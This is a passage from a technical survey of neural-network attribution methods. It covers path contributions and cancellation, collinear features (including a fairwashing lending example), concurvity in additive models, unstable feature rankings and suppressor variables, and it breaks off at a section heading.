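The path contributions add up exactly to the network's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. By the chain rule, the sum over all paths at any point on the line is the rate at which the output changes with α. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to 1 gives the total change.

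Adding the contributions of all the paths from one input gives that input's integrated gradient. Adding those of all the paths through one hidden unit gives the unit's *conductance*, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) had defined earlier in *How Important Is a Neuron?*. In a layered network, every path goes through exactly one unit per layer, so the conductances in any layer also add up to the change in the output.

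For the minimum at (5, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), the direct path from i₁ contributes 5, its path through the ReLU contributes −5, and the path from i₂ through the ReLU contributes 3. The total for i₁ is 0, as with integrated gradients, but separating the paths shows the two large contributions that cancel. The total for the ReLU is −5 + 3 = −2, which is correct because the ReLU's output rises by 2 and the network subtracts it.

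Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) had already used an equivalent path formula in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* to study how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "the boys behind the tree run", the singular noun "tree" pushes the model towards the wrong verb form, "runs". They found that the strongest path from such a noun follows the same route as the strongest path from the subject, but its contribution is negative.

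To test this, they replaced the activations on the intervening noun's main path with their averages. Accuracy rose from 80% to 92% for sentences with a plural subject and a singular intervening noun, and from 74% to 94% for the reverse. When both nouns were plural and the path had been helping, accuracy fell from 97% to 91%. The signs of the path contributions therefore matched the effects on the model's behavior.

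### Searching for the strongest paths

A network with 784 inputs and 12 hidden layers of 128 units has about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths to each output, too many to compute individually. Du and colleagues find the strongest path at a single input point by changing backpropagation so that each unit keeps the largest product instead of the sum. If the products are absolute values, one backward pass is enough, because the strongest path from a unit to the output does not depend on how the path reached that unit.

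This shortcut fails once contributions are averaged over several points. Suppose one route has products of 4 and −4 at two points, and another has 1 at both. The first is stronger at each point, but its average is 0 and the other's is 1. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) used a greedy search on the language model BERT, starting with broad groups of paths and narrowing them step by step. Such a search can miss the strongest path if it discards the group containing it early.

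Liu and colleagues guarantee the right answer with a method called branch and bound:

1. A backward pass finds the largest absolute product over all routes from each unit to the output, separately for every point on the line.
2. The search builds paths from the inputs and calculates an upper bound for each partial path. At every point, it multiplies the absolute product so far by the largest remaining product, and then averages over points. If the products so far are 0.5 and −0.2 and the largest remaining products are 2 and 3, the bound is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8.
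3. The search repeatedly takes the partial path with the highest bound and extends it by one unit in every possible way. Once a path is complete, its exact contribution replaces the bound.
4. When a complete path reaches the top of the list, no other remaining path can be stronger, so the search returns it and continues with the next.

On a laptop, the search found the 100,000 strongest of the 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths in 11 minutes. However, there is no guaranteed limit on how long the search can take, and it needs a lot of memory. Liu and colleagues estimate that one table of derivatives between two layers of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, would take up 2.5 terabytes.

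The search ranks paths by the absolute value of their finished contributions, so it can return strong positive and negative paths that cancel each other. Finding such pairs is one of its purposes.

### A toy exclusive-or

Liu and colleagues first apply their method to the function d = a + b − ab, in which a hidden unit c computes the product ab. If each input is either 0 or 2, this is an exclusive-or: the output is 2 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. (With inputs of 0 and 1, it would be an ordinary "or".)

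They compare path contributions with *path patching*, which replaces the signal on one path with its baseline value and measures the change in the output. The effect of patching a path can depend on whether the other paths are also patched. The table applies their formulas to a = b = 2 with a baseline of 0. A positive effect means that the path raises the output.

| Path | Path contribution | Effect with all other paths intact | Effect with all other paths patched |
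|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a → c → d | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| b → c → d | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| b → d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | −4 | 4 |

The output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, and only the path contributions add up to the difference of 0. Patching either path through c removes the whole product, so the first set of patching effects includes the product twice and the second omits it. The path contributions equal the Shapley values here, but not in every network.

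The total contribution of a is 0, even though setting a to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 2. The derivative with respect to a is 1 − b = −1, so a small increase in a also changes the output, lowering it. When the method averages over the line, the positive effect of a near the baseline cancels its negative effect near the input. An integrated method can therefore assign a zero contribution to a even when the output is sensitive to a to first order.

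### A "silent" neuron

The main experiment uses a network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. Liu and colleagues looked for a unit in the first hidden layer that was often active and generally important, but whose activation was only weakly correlated with its contribution to the correct answer. They selected unit 13, which is active on many images of the digit 3 but contributes little to the logit for 3. This could be because all the paths from the unit to the logit are weak, or because strong paths cancel.

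The unit has 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths to each logit through the second and third hidden layers. On images of 3, the positive and negative contributions along these paths to the logit for 3 almost cancel. The positive and negative totals are about as large as when the same unit has a strong net effect on another logit, so its low net contribution is due to cancellation, not weak paths. These totals changed little when Liu and colleagues replaced the black baseline image with a gray, white or average one.

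Liu and colleagues also patched all the unit's positive paths at once, then all its negative paths, and then all 16,384 paths, for every combination of the ten digits and ten logits. The effects closely matched the positive total, the negative total and the net contribution, respectively.

This result supports two readings of the unit's gross total. First, the total reflects real positive and negative paths, because removing either group changes the output by a large amount. Second, it reflects an effect the unit could have. If another unit switched off some of the negative paths, this unit could start to affect the output strongly, just as i₁ starts to matter in the minimum network once the ReLU turns off. A net score near zero does not show this possibility. In language models, too, a component's direct effect on the output can cancel its indirect effects through later components.

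Removing the unit, however, removes both groups of paths, so the logit hardly changes. To measure how much the logit depends on the unit, one needs the net contribution; the gross total would be misleading. Some evidence suggests that net scores work for this purpose in larger networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance, a net score, in an image classifier. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters (groups of related units) with the highest conductance and removed them one at a time. The correlation between conductance and the resulting drop in the class score was 0.79.

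The unit was also chosen because its contribution was unusual for its level of activity. This example shows that strong paths can cancel in a trained network, but not how often they do.

### Attention heads and a model of the retina

Liu and colleagues found cancellation in two other kinds of network. The first is a vision transformer, an image classifier in which each block has 12 attention heads that move information between parts of the image. Information can also bypass the heads through the residual stream, which carries it directly from block to block. Two chosen blocks are therefore connected by 144 paths that pass through one head in each block, plus paths that bypass the heads in one or both blocks.

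For four classes of object, with 50 images each, the paths through a head in both block 1 and block 5 had positive and negative totals of similar size, so their net contribution was small. Most of the output came from other paths. The pattern of contributions from pairs of heads also changed sign between images of the same class. Liu and colleagues averaged over the images before calculating the totals, so the totals omit any cancellation between images. They do not claim to know what the pairs of heads compute.

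The second network models the mouse retina. It predicts how 36 ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain, respond to films of natural scenes. It has two hidden layers with 16 channels each, so each ganglion cell has 16 × 16 = 256 channel-level paths. Across the 36 cells, the gross total ranged from 2.7 to 12.8 times the net output, with a median of 6.2. Negative contributions made up 45% of the gross total.

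There are signs that this cancellation reflects how the model works. For one cell studied in detail, the negative paths became active just as the positive paths peaked, which suggests that they sharpen the response instead of constantly suppressing it. Cells that respond to increases in light also had path patterns more similar to each other's than to those of cells that respond to decreases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.35 within types and 0.18 between them.

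The exact ratio depends on the baseline, with a median of 6.2 for an average image and 8.2 for a gray one. It also describes the model and may not hold for real retinas. The model's predictions had a median correlation of only 0.42 with the recorded activity, or 0.60 after correcting for noise in the recordings.

### Why gross totals depend on how the network is divided

To measure how common cancellation was in the digit network, Liu and colleagues calculated the ratio of gross to net contribution for every combination of first-hidden-layer unit, digit and logit. This gave 12,400 cases with a nonzero gross contribution. They calculated the ratio twice, dividing each unit's contribution first among its 128 connections to the next layer and then among its 16,384 paths. The net contribution was the same both times, but the ratio was about three times as high for paths. Networks trained from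 three random seeds gave nearly identical distributions.

The difference arises because each connection's contribution is the sum of 128 paths, some of which cancel. A smaller example shows that the choice of groups matters as well as their number. Suppose a unit has four paths to the output, each passing through unit P or Q in the next layer and then R or S in the layer after that.

| | Through R | Through S | Total |
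|---|---|---|---|
| Through P | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Through Q | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Total | +6 | −6 | 0 |

The gross total over the four paths is 12. Grouping the paths by P and Q gives |+1| + |−1| = 2, but grouping them by R and S gives 12 again. Treating the unit as a whole gives 0. Lu and colleagues make a related point about their language model, which they divide into either gates (groups of units) or single neurons. The choice changes the paths and the size of their contributions, but not what the model computes.

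The way a function is written also affects gross totals. There are at least three ways to write the minimum of i₁ and i₂, which give the following results for i₁ at (5, 3):

| Network | Contributions of i₁ | Net derivative | Gross sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂) | +1, −1 | 0 | 2 |
| i₂ − ReLU(i₂ − i₁) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½(i₁ + i₂) − ½ReLU(i₁ − i₂) − ½ReLU(i₂ − i₁) | +½, −½, 0 | 0 | 1 |

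Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to be the same for any two networks that give the same output for every input, a property they call *implementation invariance*. Net derivatives have this property, but gross path totals lack it, which is a serious defect in a measure of how much the output depends on an input. The defect matters less if the aim is to describe the mechanism inside one network, since the three networks above compute the minimum differently.

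The best evidence on how much cancellation to expect by chance comes from research on *interval bound propagation*, a method for bounding how far a network's output could move if every input changed by up to a fixed amount. It works one layer at a time using absolute weights, so its bound sums gross sensitivities over paths. For a linear network, the exact range depends on absolute net derivatives instead. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, call the exact range divided by the bound "tightness", which is a net-to-gross ratio with both parts summed over all inputs.

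They proved that in an untrained linear network with two layers of random weights, the ratio of net to gross sensitivity is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hidden units. The ratio also falls exponentially with depth. In the two-layer network, it is about 0.056 with 500 hidden units. By the same formula, it is about 0.11 with 128 hidden units, so gross sensitivity is about nine times the net before any training. The threefold increase that Liu and colleagues measured is therefore not enough to show that training caused paths to cancel. Its consistency across random seeds is not enough either, because chance cancellation would be equally consistent.

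However, training can greatly change the ratio. Mao and colleagues trained the same four-layer architecture to classify small images, using several methods meant to make it robust to small input changes. Training on deliberately altered images gave a ratio of 0.001 and an accuracy of 81.2%. Training on the interval bound, which penalizes gross sensitivity, gave a ratio of 0.803 for the same size of input change, but accuracy fell to 63.0%. With larger input changes, the ratio reached 0.977 and accuracy fell to 42.2%.

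A plausible explanation for the loss of accuracy is that preventing cancellation restricts the functions a network can represent. For the ratio to be exactly 1 in a two-layer linear network, all the paths between any given input and output must have the same sign. Mao and colleagues show that this requirement is severely restrictive. If the network has ten inputs and ten outputs and none of its weights or net derivatives is zero, only 19 of the 100 net derivatives can have freely chosen signs.

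## Collinear features and weights of opposite sign

Two paths from one input always change together because the network computes both from that input. Separate input features change together only if they are related in the data, and partial derivatives ignore that relationship. *Collinear features* are input features that are exactly or nearly linear combinations of one another in the data, such as a person's height in inches and in centimetres. A model can give them large weights whose effects cancel in every real example, but an absolute Jacobian score adds up the absolute values of those weights as if the features could vary independently.

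### Weights that the data leave open

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. If w is the list of weights and x the list of features, the total is w·x and its gradient is w. Suppose that another list of weights, ŵ, satisfies ŵ·x = 0 for every example in the data. Then, for any number λ,

(w + λŵ)·x = w·x + λ(ŵ·x) = w·x.

The weights w and w + λŵ give the same prediction for every example, so they have the same accuracy on any data of this kind. Their gradients differ by λŵ. Since λ can be as large as we like, the sum of the absolute weights has no upper limit.

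If two examples differ by v, then ŵ·v = 0, so both sets of weights have the same directional derivative along v. The data determine the derivatives along such differences but not in other directions.

Each independent linear relation among the features gives another ŵ. If the relation includes a constant, so that ŵ·x = b, changing the model's intercept compensates for it. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a linear model with more features than observations always has collinear features. With 20,000 gene measurements from each of 100 patients, for example, there are at least 19,900 independent choices of ŵ.

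### A lending model with a redundant feature

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, show how a bank could use this freedom to disguise discrimination. Their model decides on loans by logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income runs from 0 to 1. The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, so gender accounts for 90% of the absolute gradient. A man's total is 1.8 higher than that of a woman with the same income, while income can change the total by at most 0.1.

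The bank then adds a third feature, the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Every applicant therefore satisfies ŵ·x = 0 with ŵ = (0, 0.4, −1). Adding 1,000 times ŵ to the weights gives

(0.9, 0.1, 0) + 1000 · (0, 0.4, −1) = (0.9, 400.1, −1000).

For an applicant who has an income of 0.5 and has paid 0.2 in tax, income now contributes 200.05 to the total and tax contributes −200, so the total is still 0.05. The table also includes a much smaller change, with λ = 1.

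| λ | Gender weight | Income weight | Tax weight | Gender's share of absolute gradient | Effect of one more unit of income, with its tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −1 | 37.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 | 0.06% | 0.1 |

All three models give the same decision for every applicant. With λ = 1, tax already has the largest weight, although it adds no information beyond what income provides.

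Multiplying each weight by the applicant's feature value, another common attribution method, does not solve the problem. For a man with an income of 0.5, the last model's attributions are 0.9 for gender, 200.05 for income and −200 for tax, so gender's share of the absolute total is 0.2%. If we add the signed attributions for income and tax before taking absolute values, their sum is 0.05 and gender's share returns to 95%.

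The weight on gender is 0.9 in all three rows, so an auditor who looked at the weight itself would still find the discrimination. Gender's share has collapsed because the denominator is a gross total. A different redundant feature could hide the weight as well. If the application form also recorded a title that always matched gender, the bank could move the whole 0.9 to the title, and the partial derivative with respect to gender would be 0.

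### Curved data and image classifiers

The pixels of natural images rarely satisfy an exact linear relation, but most combinations of pixel values look like static and never occur. Researchers often assume that real images lie on or near a *data manifold*, a lower-dimensional subset of the possible inputs. The manifold can be curved, so the directions that lead off it can change from point to point.

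Anders and colleagues prove a general version of the lending example for smooth manifolds. They assume that the inputs have D dimensions, that the manifold has d dimensions, with d much smaller than D, and that the classifier's partial derivatives are bounded. For any target gradient, such as a picture of a number, there is another classifier that agrees with the original everywhere on the manifold and whose gradient differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D. The bound applies after both gradients are rescaled to have entries between −0.5 and 0.5. In one experiment, they estimated that images of 784 pixels had a manifold of about 30 dimensions, which would make d/D about 0.04.

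The proof builds the new classifier in small regions, each with coordinates where the first d run along the manifold and the others measure the distance from it. In each region, it adds to the original function a term that multiplies each of these distances by the desired derivative. Every distance is 0 on the manifold, so the term changes no prediction there, but it changes the derivative in each direction that leads off the manifold. The proof then joins the regions smoothly with a weighted average. The weights always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0 and do not affect the result.

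However, the exact bound can fail in ordinary pixel coordinates. Suppose ten inputs are equal in every example and the classifier's score is half their sum. Raising all ten by 1 raises the score by 5, so the partial derivatives of any classifier that agrees with this one on the data must sum to 5. A target of −0.5 for every input sums to −5, so the mean squared error is at least 1, above the bound of 1/10. The partial derivatives can still vary freely in the other nine directions, which keep their sum at 5. This variation can raise the sum of their absolute values without limit, but cannot lower it below 5, the size of the net effect.

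To test the idea, Anders and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small color photographs (CIFAR10). They then fine-tuned copies to reproduce the originals' outputs while producing attribution maps in the shape of the number 42. They used four attribution methods, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients. For the maps, they summed absolute values over each pixel's color channels and normalised the total to 1.

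On test images, the maps closely resembled the target, with a structural similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy fell by at most 0.13 percentage points for digits, 0.24 for clothing and 0.94 for photographs, so the manipulated networks behaved almost like the originals. A single manipulated network could also make the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients all misleading.

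These experiments show that someone who sets out to find such a network can do so, but not that ordinary training produces them. Anders and colleagues do argue that training leaves the off-manifold part of any gradient essentially random, and their attribution maps became less noisy when they removed that part by projecting gradients onto the data manifold.

### When ordinary fitting gives opposite signs

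If features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, the data do determine the weights, but imprecisely. Suppose that a target y equals β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The two features are standardised, which means that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. A researcher estimates β₁ and β₂ from n observations by least squares. To find out which aspects of the weights the data determine well, we can rewrite the model as

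β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ = (β₁ + β₂) · (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (β₁ − β₂) · (x₁ − x₂)/2.

The half-sum (x₁ + x₂)/2 has variance (1 + ρ)/2 and the half-difference (x₁ − x₂)/2 has variance (1 − ρ)/2. They are uncorrelated, so least squares estimates their coefficients separately. The variance of each estimate is σ² divided by n times the variance of the quantity it multiplies:

variance of the estimated β₁ + β₂ = 2σ² / (n(1 + ρ)),

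variance of the estimated β₁ − β₂ = 2σ² / (n(1 − ρ)).

With ρ = 0.99, n = 100 and σ = 1, the standard deviations are about 0.10 for the sum of the estimated weights and 1.41 for their difference. We can therefore estimate the effect of both features rising together quite precisely, but the data give little information about how to divide that effect between them. As ρ approaches 1, the features almost never move separately, so the variance of the difference grows without limit.

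Two weights have opposite signs exactly when their difference is larger in absolute value than their sum. The gross sensitivity, |β₁| + |β₂|, equals the larger of these two absolute values. Suppose both true weights are 0.5, so their sum is 1 and their difference is 0. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, the estimates behave as follows.

| Correlation | Observations | Standard deviation of sum | Standard deviation of difference | Chance of opposite signs | Average gross sensitivity |
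|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.14 | almost 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.41 | 48% | 1.4 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 0.10 | 14.1 | 94% | 11 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.14 | almost 0 | 1.0 |

With 100 observations and a correlation of 0.99 between two features, their weights have opposite signs almost half the time, but gross sensitivity overstates their joint effect by only 40% on average. Serious inflation requires a much higher correlation or fewer observations. It can occur without any deception, and without any benefit from subtracting one feature from the other, such as removing noise.

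Regularisation usually prevents this. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If x₁ and x₂ are identical, predictions depend only on the sum of the weights, s, and not on their difference, δ. The penalty is proportional to

w₁² + w₂² = (s² + δ²)/2,

which is smallest when δ = 0. Ridge regression therefore gives duplicated features equal weights of the same sign, and nothing cancels. Minimum-norm fitting, which chooses the smallest weights among all those that fit the data equally well, gives the same result. In the lending example it would give income a weight of about 0.086 and tax a weight of about 0.034, instead of 400.1 and −1,000.

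When features are almost identical, a modest ridge penalty makes weights of opposite sign very unlikely. With a correlation of 0.99 and 100 observations, a penalty of 10 times the sum of squared weights multiplies the estimated sum of the two weights by 0.95 and their estimated difference by 0.09. The standard deviation of the difference falls from 1.41 to 0.13. The lasso penalizes gross sensitivity directly, because its penalty is proportional to the sum of absolute weights. For duplicated features, its solution can divide the total weight in any way that avoids opposite signs, such as 1 and 0, but it cannot be 2 and −1.

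Gradient descent can have a similar effect without any penalty. If two features are identical, their weights receive identical updates, so the difference between the weights never changes. Weights that start at (0, 0) and need to sum to 1 end at (0.5, 0.5). Weights that start at (2, −2) end at (2.5, −1.5), because their difference stays 4. The final weights have opposite signs when the initial difference is larger than the sum that fits the data.

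*Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) makes a more general version of this argument for neural networks. Each update to a layer's weights is a combination of the layer's input activations, so learning changes the weights only in directions that occur in those activations. The network's Jacobian aligns increasingly with these directions during training. Ordinary training therefore does not generally tend to create large cancelling weights for duplicated inputs, but it can leave some in place from random initialization.

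The signs of the weights are also not enough to identify cancellation. If x₂ = −x₁, ridge regression gives the two features weights of equal size and opposite sign. When x₁ rises, x₂ falls, and both changes move the prediction in the same direction. The contributions cancel only if they have opposite signs when the features change as they do in the data.

### Self-cancelling terms in additive models

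The same ambiguity affects models with curved responses. An additive model predicts a target by applying a separate function to each feature and adding the results, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … . In a neural additive model, each function is a small neural network. Researchers value these models because they can plot each function to see the feature's contribution. The plots can mislead when the data has *concurvity*, meaning that there are functions g₁, g₂, …, not all zero, whose sum g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … is constant over the data. Adding any multiple of these functions to the model's own shifts every prediction on the data by the same constant, which the intercept can absorb.

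*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) reports two relevant toy examples. In the first, the target equals x₁, and x₂ is independent of x₁, correlated with it at 0.9, or identical to it. When the two were identical, neural additive models used both, and both contributions rose with the target. In the second, x₁ is a normally distributed random number z, and x₂ and the target both equal |z|. The two features are uncorrelated, so a test for linear collinearity would not flag them, but a network can turn x₁ into a copy of x₂ by taking its absolute value. The networks did something close to this, and the two learned contributions had a correlation of 0.92. In both examples the contributions added together instead of cancelling, which supports the view that collinearity permits cancellation but does not force it.

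Cancellation occurred in NeuralProphet, a forecasting model that represents a time series as a sum of repeating patterns, each made up of waves. The seventh wave in a weekly pattern and the first wave in a daily pattern both have a period of one day, so the model can add a multiple of this wave to one pattern and subtract it from the other. NeuralProphet's default of three weekly waves avoids this overlap but fitted the test series poorly. When Siems and colleagues used 400 waves for each pattern, 57 overlapped. The fit improved, but the daily and weekly patterns contained large high-frequency swings that cancelled when added.

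Random starting weights may explain the difference from the toy examples. Each overlapping wave is like a duplicated feature, and its two weights keep their initial difference under plain gradient descent. High-frequency waves tend to contribute little to a series, so their two weights need only a small sum. A random initial difference can easily be larger than that sum, giving the weights opposite signs. Siems and colleagues did not test this explanation.

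In real data on California house prices, the contributions of the number of households and the population also largely cancelled. The importance score was the average absolute deviation of a feature's contribution from its mean. This score ignores cancellation between features, so both features could appear important even though their joint effect was small. Across 60 random starts, the importance scores of strongly correlated features also varied widely.

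As a remedy, they add a penalty during training equal to the average absolute correlation between every pair of learned contributions. If all the correlations are 0, concurvity is impossible, because uncorrelated quantities that vary cannot add up to a constant. In the second toy example, the penalty reduced the correlation from 0.92 to −0.03 with little loss of accuracy. In the forecasting model, it separated the daily and weekly patterns with a small loss of accuracy. For the California data, it reduced the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 and flattened the contributions of households and population, but the average test error rose 10%, from about 0.58 to 0.64.

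The penalty may be stricter than is needed to avoid cancellation. It uses absolute correlations, so it discourages two contributions from rising together as strongly as it discourages them from offsetting each other. Only offsetting makes gross importance larger than the joint effect. The penalty is designed more broadly to make each contribution distinct.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, question whether the penalty achieves that aim. When two features are identical, it makes the model use only one, selected arbitrarily. They also fitted models to a function that includes the minimum of two strongly correlated features. A stronger penalty made the learned contributions less correlated, but they still depended on each other nonlinearly, so neither feature's plot showed its effect alone.

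Accuracy doesn't always settle the choice between models either. In another of their examples, a target depends directly on features 1, 5 and 6, but feature 3 can stand in for feature 5. A model with features 1, 5 and 6 had an error of 0.528 and one with features 1, 3 and 6 had an error of 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between random starts. However, *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) reports a benchmark on which four ways of fitting an additive model learned closely matching functions. How much equally accurate models can differ depends on how strongly the features in a data set are related.

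### Attributions for pairs and across models

An attribution for a group of features can show cancellation that is not visible in separate attributions. *Joint Shapley Values* (Harris, Pymar and Rowat, 2021) extends the Shapley value from single features to sets. A set's value is its average effect on the prediction when its features become known together. The overall score is the average of each example's absolute value.

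In a simulation with three features, Harris and colleagues set x₂ = 1 − x₁ and used the model f = x₁ + x₂, so the prediction is always 1. The features x₁ and x₂ each scored 0.122, but the pair scored 0. The single scores are positive because the method combines the known value of x₁ with values of x₂ from other examples. For instance, it may pair an x₁ of 0.9 with an x₂ of 0.6, and the model then returns 1.5, which it never does on real data. The pair scores 0 because both values come from the same example, so their sum is always 1. They call this a cancellation effect.

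For f = x₁ − x₂ the single scores were again 0.122, so they do not distinguish the two models. The pair's score rose to 0.098, from 0.062 when the features were independent. Here the features move in opposite directions, so weights of equal sign cancel and weights of opposite sign reinforce each other. Harris and colleagues warn that a raised or lowered score can have more than one cause. Even when x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is either 0 or 1, x₁ scores lower in a model that multiplies the two than in a model that adds them.

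Collinearity can also make attributions unreliable without cancellation. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider three properties of an importance ranking. A ranking is faithful if it matches the importance scores of the model it describes, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it ranks every pair of features. Suppose retraining can produce one model that relies more on feature A and another that relies more on feature B. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say A above B. If the ranking is also stable, it puts A above B for both models, which is unfaithful to the model that relies more on B, so no ranking can have all three properties.

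Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. In a breast cancer data set, two measures of tumor size had a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between retrained tree-based models and 40% of comparisons between neural networks. To check whether the attribution method was causing the changes, they explained one fixed network 20 times with different random samples, and the order of these two features never changed. High correlation alone does not make the order unstable. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its order changed only 2% of the time.

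*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) traces part of the instability in tree-based models to the order of training. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to use feature A of a correlated pair, the remaining errors make later trees slightly more likely to use A, and A accumulates most of the importance. Averaging attributions over independently trained models reduces this effect. On the breast cancer data, it raised the agreement between repeated runs' rankings from 0.376 to 0.925.

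When weights can cancel, averaging them before taking absolute values can give a different result from averaging them after. Suppose that retraining gives duplicated features the weights (2.5, −1.5) in one model and (−1.5, 2.5) in another. The average signed weights are (0.5, 0.5), and their absolute values sum to 1, the correct joint effect. The average absolute weights are (2, 2). They are stable and treat the features equally, but they sum to 4, the same inflated total as in each model. Of the two papers by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, *First-Mover Bias* averages signed attributions for each example, while *The Attribution Impossibility* averages absolute ones.

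### When one feature changes alone

The partial derivatives are still correct. In the disguised lending model, raising income alone by a small amount does change the total at a rate of 400.1. Caraker and colleagues similarly regard Shapley-based attributions as correct for each model, even when the ranking changes between models. Salih (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Dependent Features*, objects that holding the other features constant is unrealistic when features are collinear. That is a good objection if the aim is to describe how the model treats the people in the data, but sometimes one feature does change alone.

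One such situation is a clerical error. If a clerk records an applicant's tax 0.002 too high, the disguised model's total falls by 2, which is more than the difference of 1.8 between a man and a woman with the same income. The original model ignores tax, so the error does not affect it.

A change in the law can also break the relation between the features. Suppose the tax rate falls from 40% to 35%. In the disguised model, an extra unit of income then changes the total by 400.1 − 350 = 50.1 instead of 0.1. An applicant with an income of 0.5 gains about 25 points, so the bank approves nearly everyone, regardless of gender. If the rate rises to 45%, it rejects nearly everyone. The original model's decisions stay the same under either rate. The two models were indistinguishable on the old data but now behave completely differently, and the large partial derivatives were a correct warning of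 this.

Even so, the sum of the absolute partial derivatives, 1,401, gives the rate of change when gender and income rise while tax falls, all at the same speed, not when income or tax changes alone. The relevant figure is 1,000 for a clerical error in the tax record and 0.1 for a rise in income under the old tax rate. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank discriminates should compare a man and a woman with the same income and tax. Their totals differ by 1.8 under either model.

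## Suppressor variables, where subtraction is useful

The large offsetting weights in the disguised lending model do not improve its accuracy. In other models, weights of opposite sign make the predictions accurate, because the model subtracts one feature to remove noise from another. A *suppressor variable* is a feature that helps a model in this way despite having no statistical association with the target.

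*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can diagnose the disease more accurately by adjusting for the patient's age, which makes age a suppressor. In an example from *Feature salience* (2026), a watermark overlaps an object in an image, and a good model uses the rest of the watermark to remove the overlapping part from the object.

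### Subtracting the noise

The simplest case, which Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use as their starting point, has a target z that is either 1 or −1 and two features,

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η,

where η is noise that is independent of z. The model f = x₁ − x₂ always equals z. For example, if z = 1 and η = −3, then x₁ = −2, which has the wrong sign, but −2 − (−3) = 1.

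If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, the sign of x₁ alone gives the right answer 84% of the time. The sign of x₂ alone does no better than chance, at 50%, but the two features together are right every time. Only weights in the ratio 1 to −1 remove all the noise, so the ratio is determined here, unlike in cases of collinearity where the weights are undetermined. If we did not allow negative weights, the best linear model would ignore x₂ and its accuracy would fall to 84%.

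The gradient of f is (1, −1), so an absolute score ranks the two features equally. The table shows what happens when the signal or the noise changes, and when x₂ changes by itself.

| What rises by 1 | Contribution through x₁ | Contribution through x₂ | Net derivative | Gross sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal z | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise η | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| x₂ alone | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

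The directional derivative is 0 along the shared noise direction (1, 1) and 1 along the signal direction (1, 0). Gross sensitivity would rank the noise above the signal, although the output contains no noise.

### The best weights when only some of the noise is shared

Wilming and colleagues then let the noise in the two features differ. The noise in x₁ has standard deviation s₁, and x₂ consists only of noise, with standard deviation s₂. The two noise terms are both normal, have correlation c, and are independent of z, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

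We can find the best model by estimating the noise in x₁ from x₂. The best estimate is (cs₁/s₂)x₂, and subtracting it gives

f = x₁ − (cs₁/s₂)x₂.

This equals z plus leftover noise with variance s₁²(1 − c²). The leftover noise is independent of x₂, so x₂ cannot improve the prediction further. The optimal weights are therefore proportional to (1, −cs₁/s₂).

Wilming and colleagues get the same result from a general formula. For two normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix Σ, the optimal weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class averages. Here μ₁ = (1, 0) and μ₂ = (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0) and the weights are proportional to the first column of Σ⁻¹. That column is proportional to (s₂², −cs₁s₂), and dividing by s₂² gives (1, −cs₁/s₂).

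With s₁ = s₂ = 1 and c = 0.8, the best model is f = x₁ − 0.8x₂, which is right 95% of the time, compared with 84% for x₁ alone. When x₂ is higher by 1 in the data, x₁ is higher by 0.8 on average, so the average output stays the same.

The suppressor can also have the larger weight. If c = −0.8, s₁² = 1 and s₂² = 0.15, the weight on x₂ is about twice the weight on x₁, so a ranking by absolute weight puts the suppressor first. Both weights are positive here because the noise in x₁ tends to fall when x₂ rises, and the model removes that noise by adding x₂.

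### Which methods give the suppressor a score of zero

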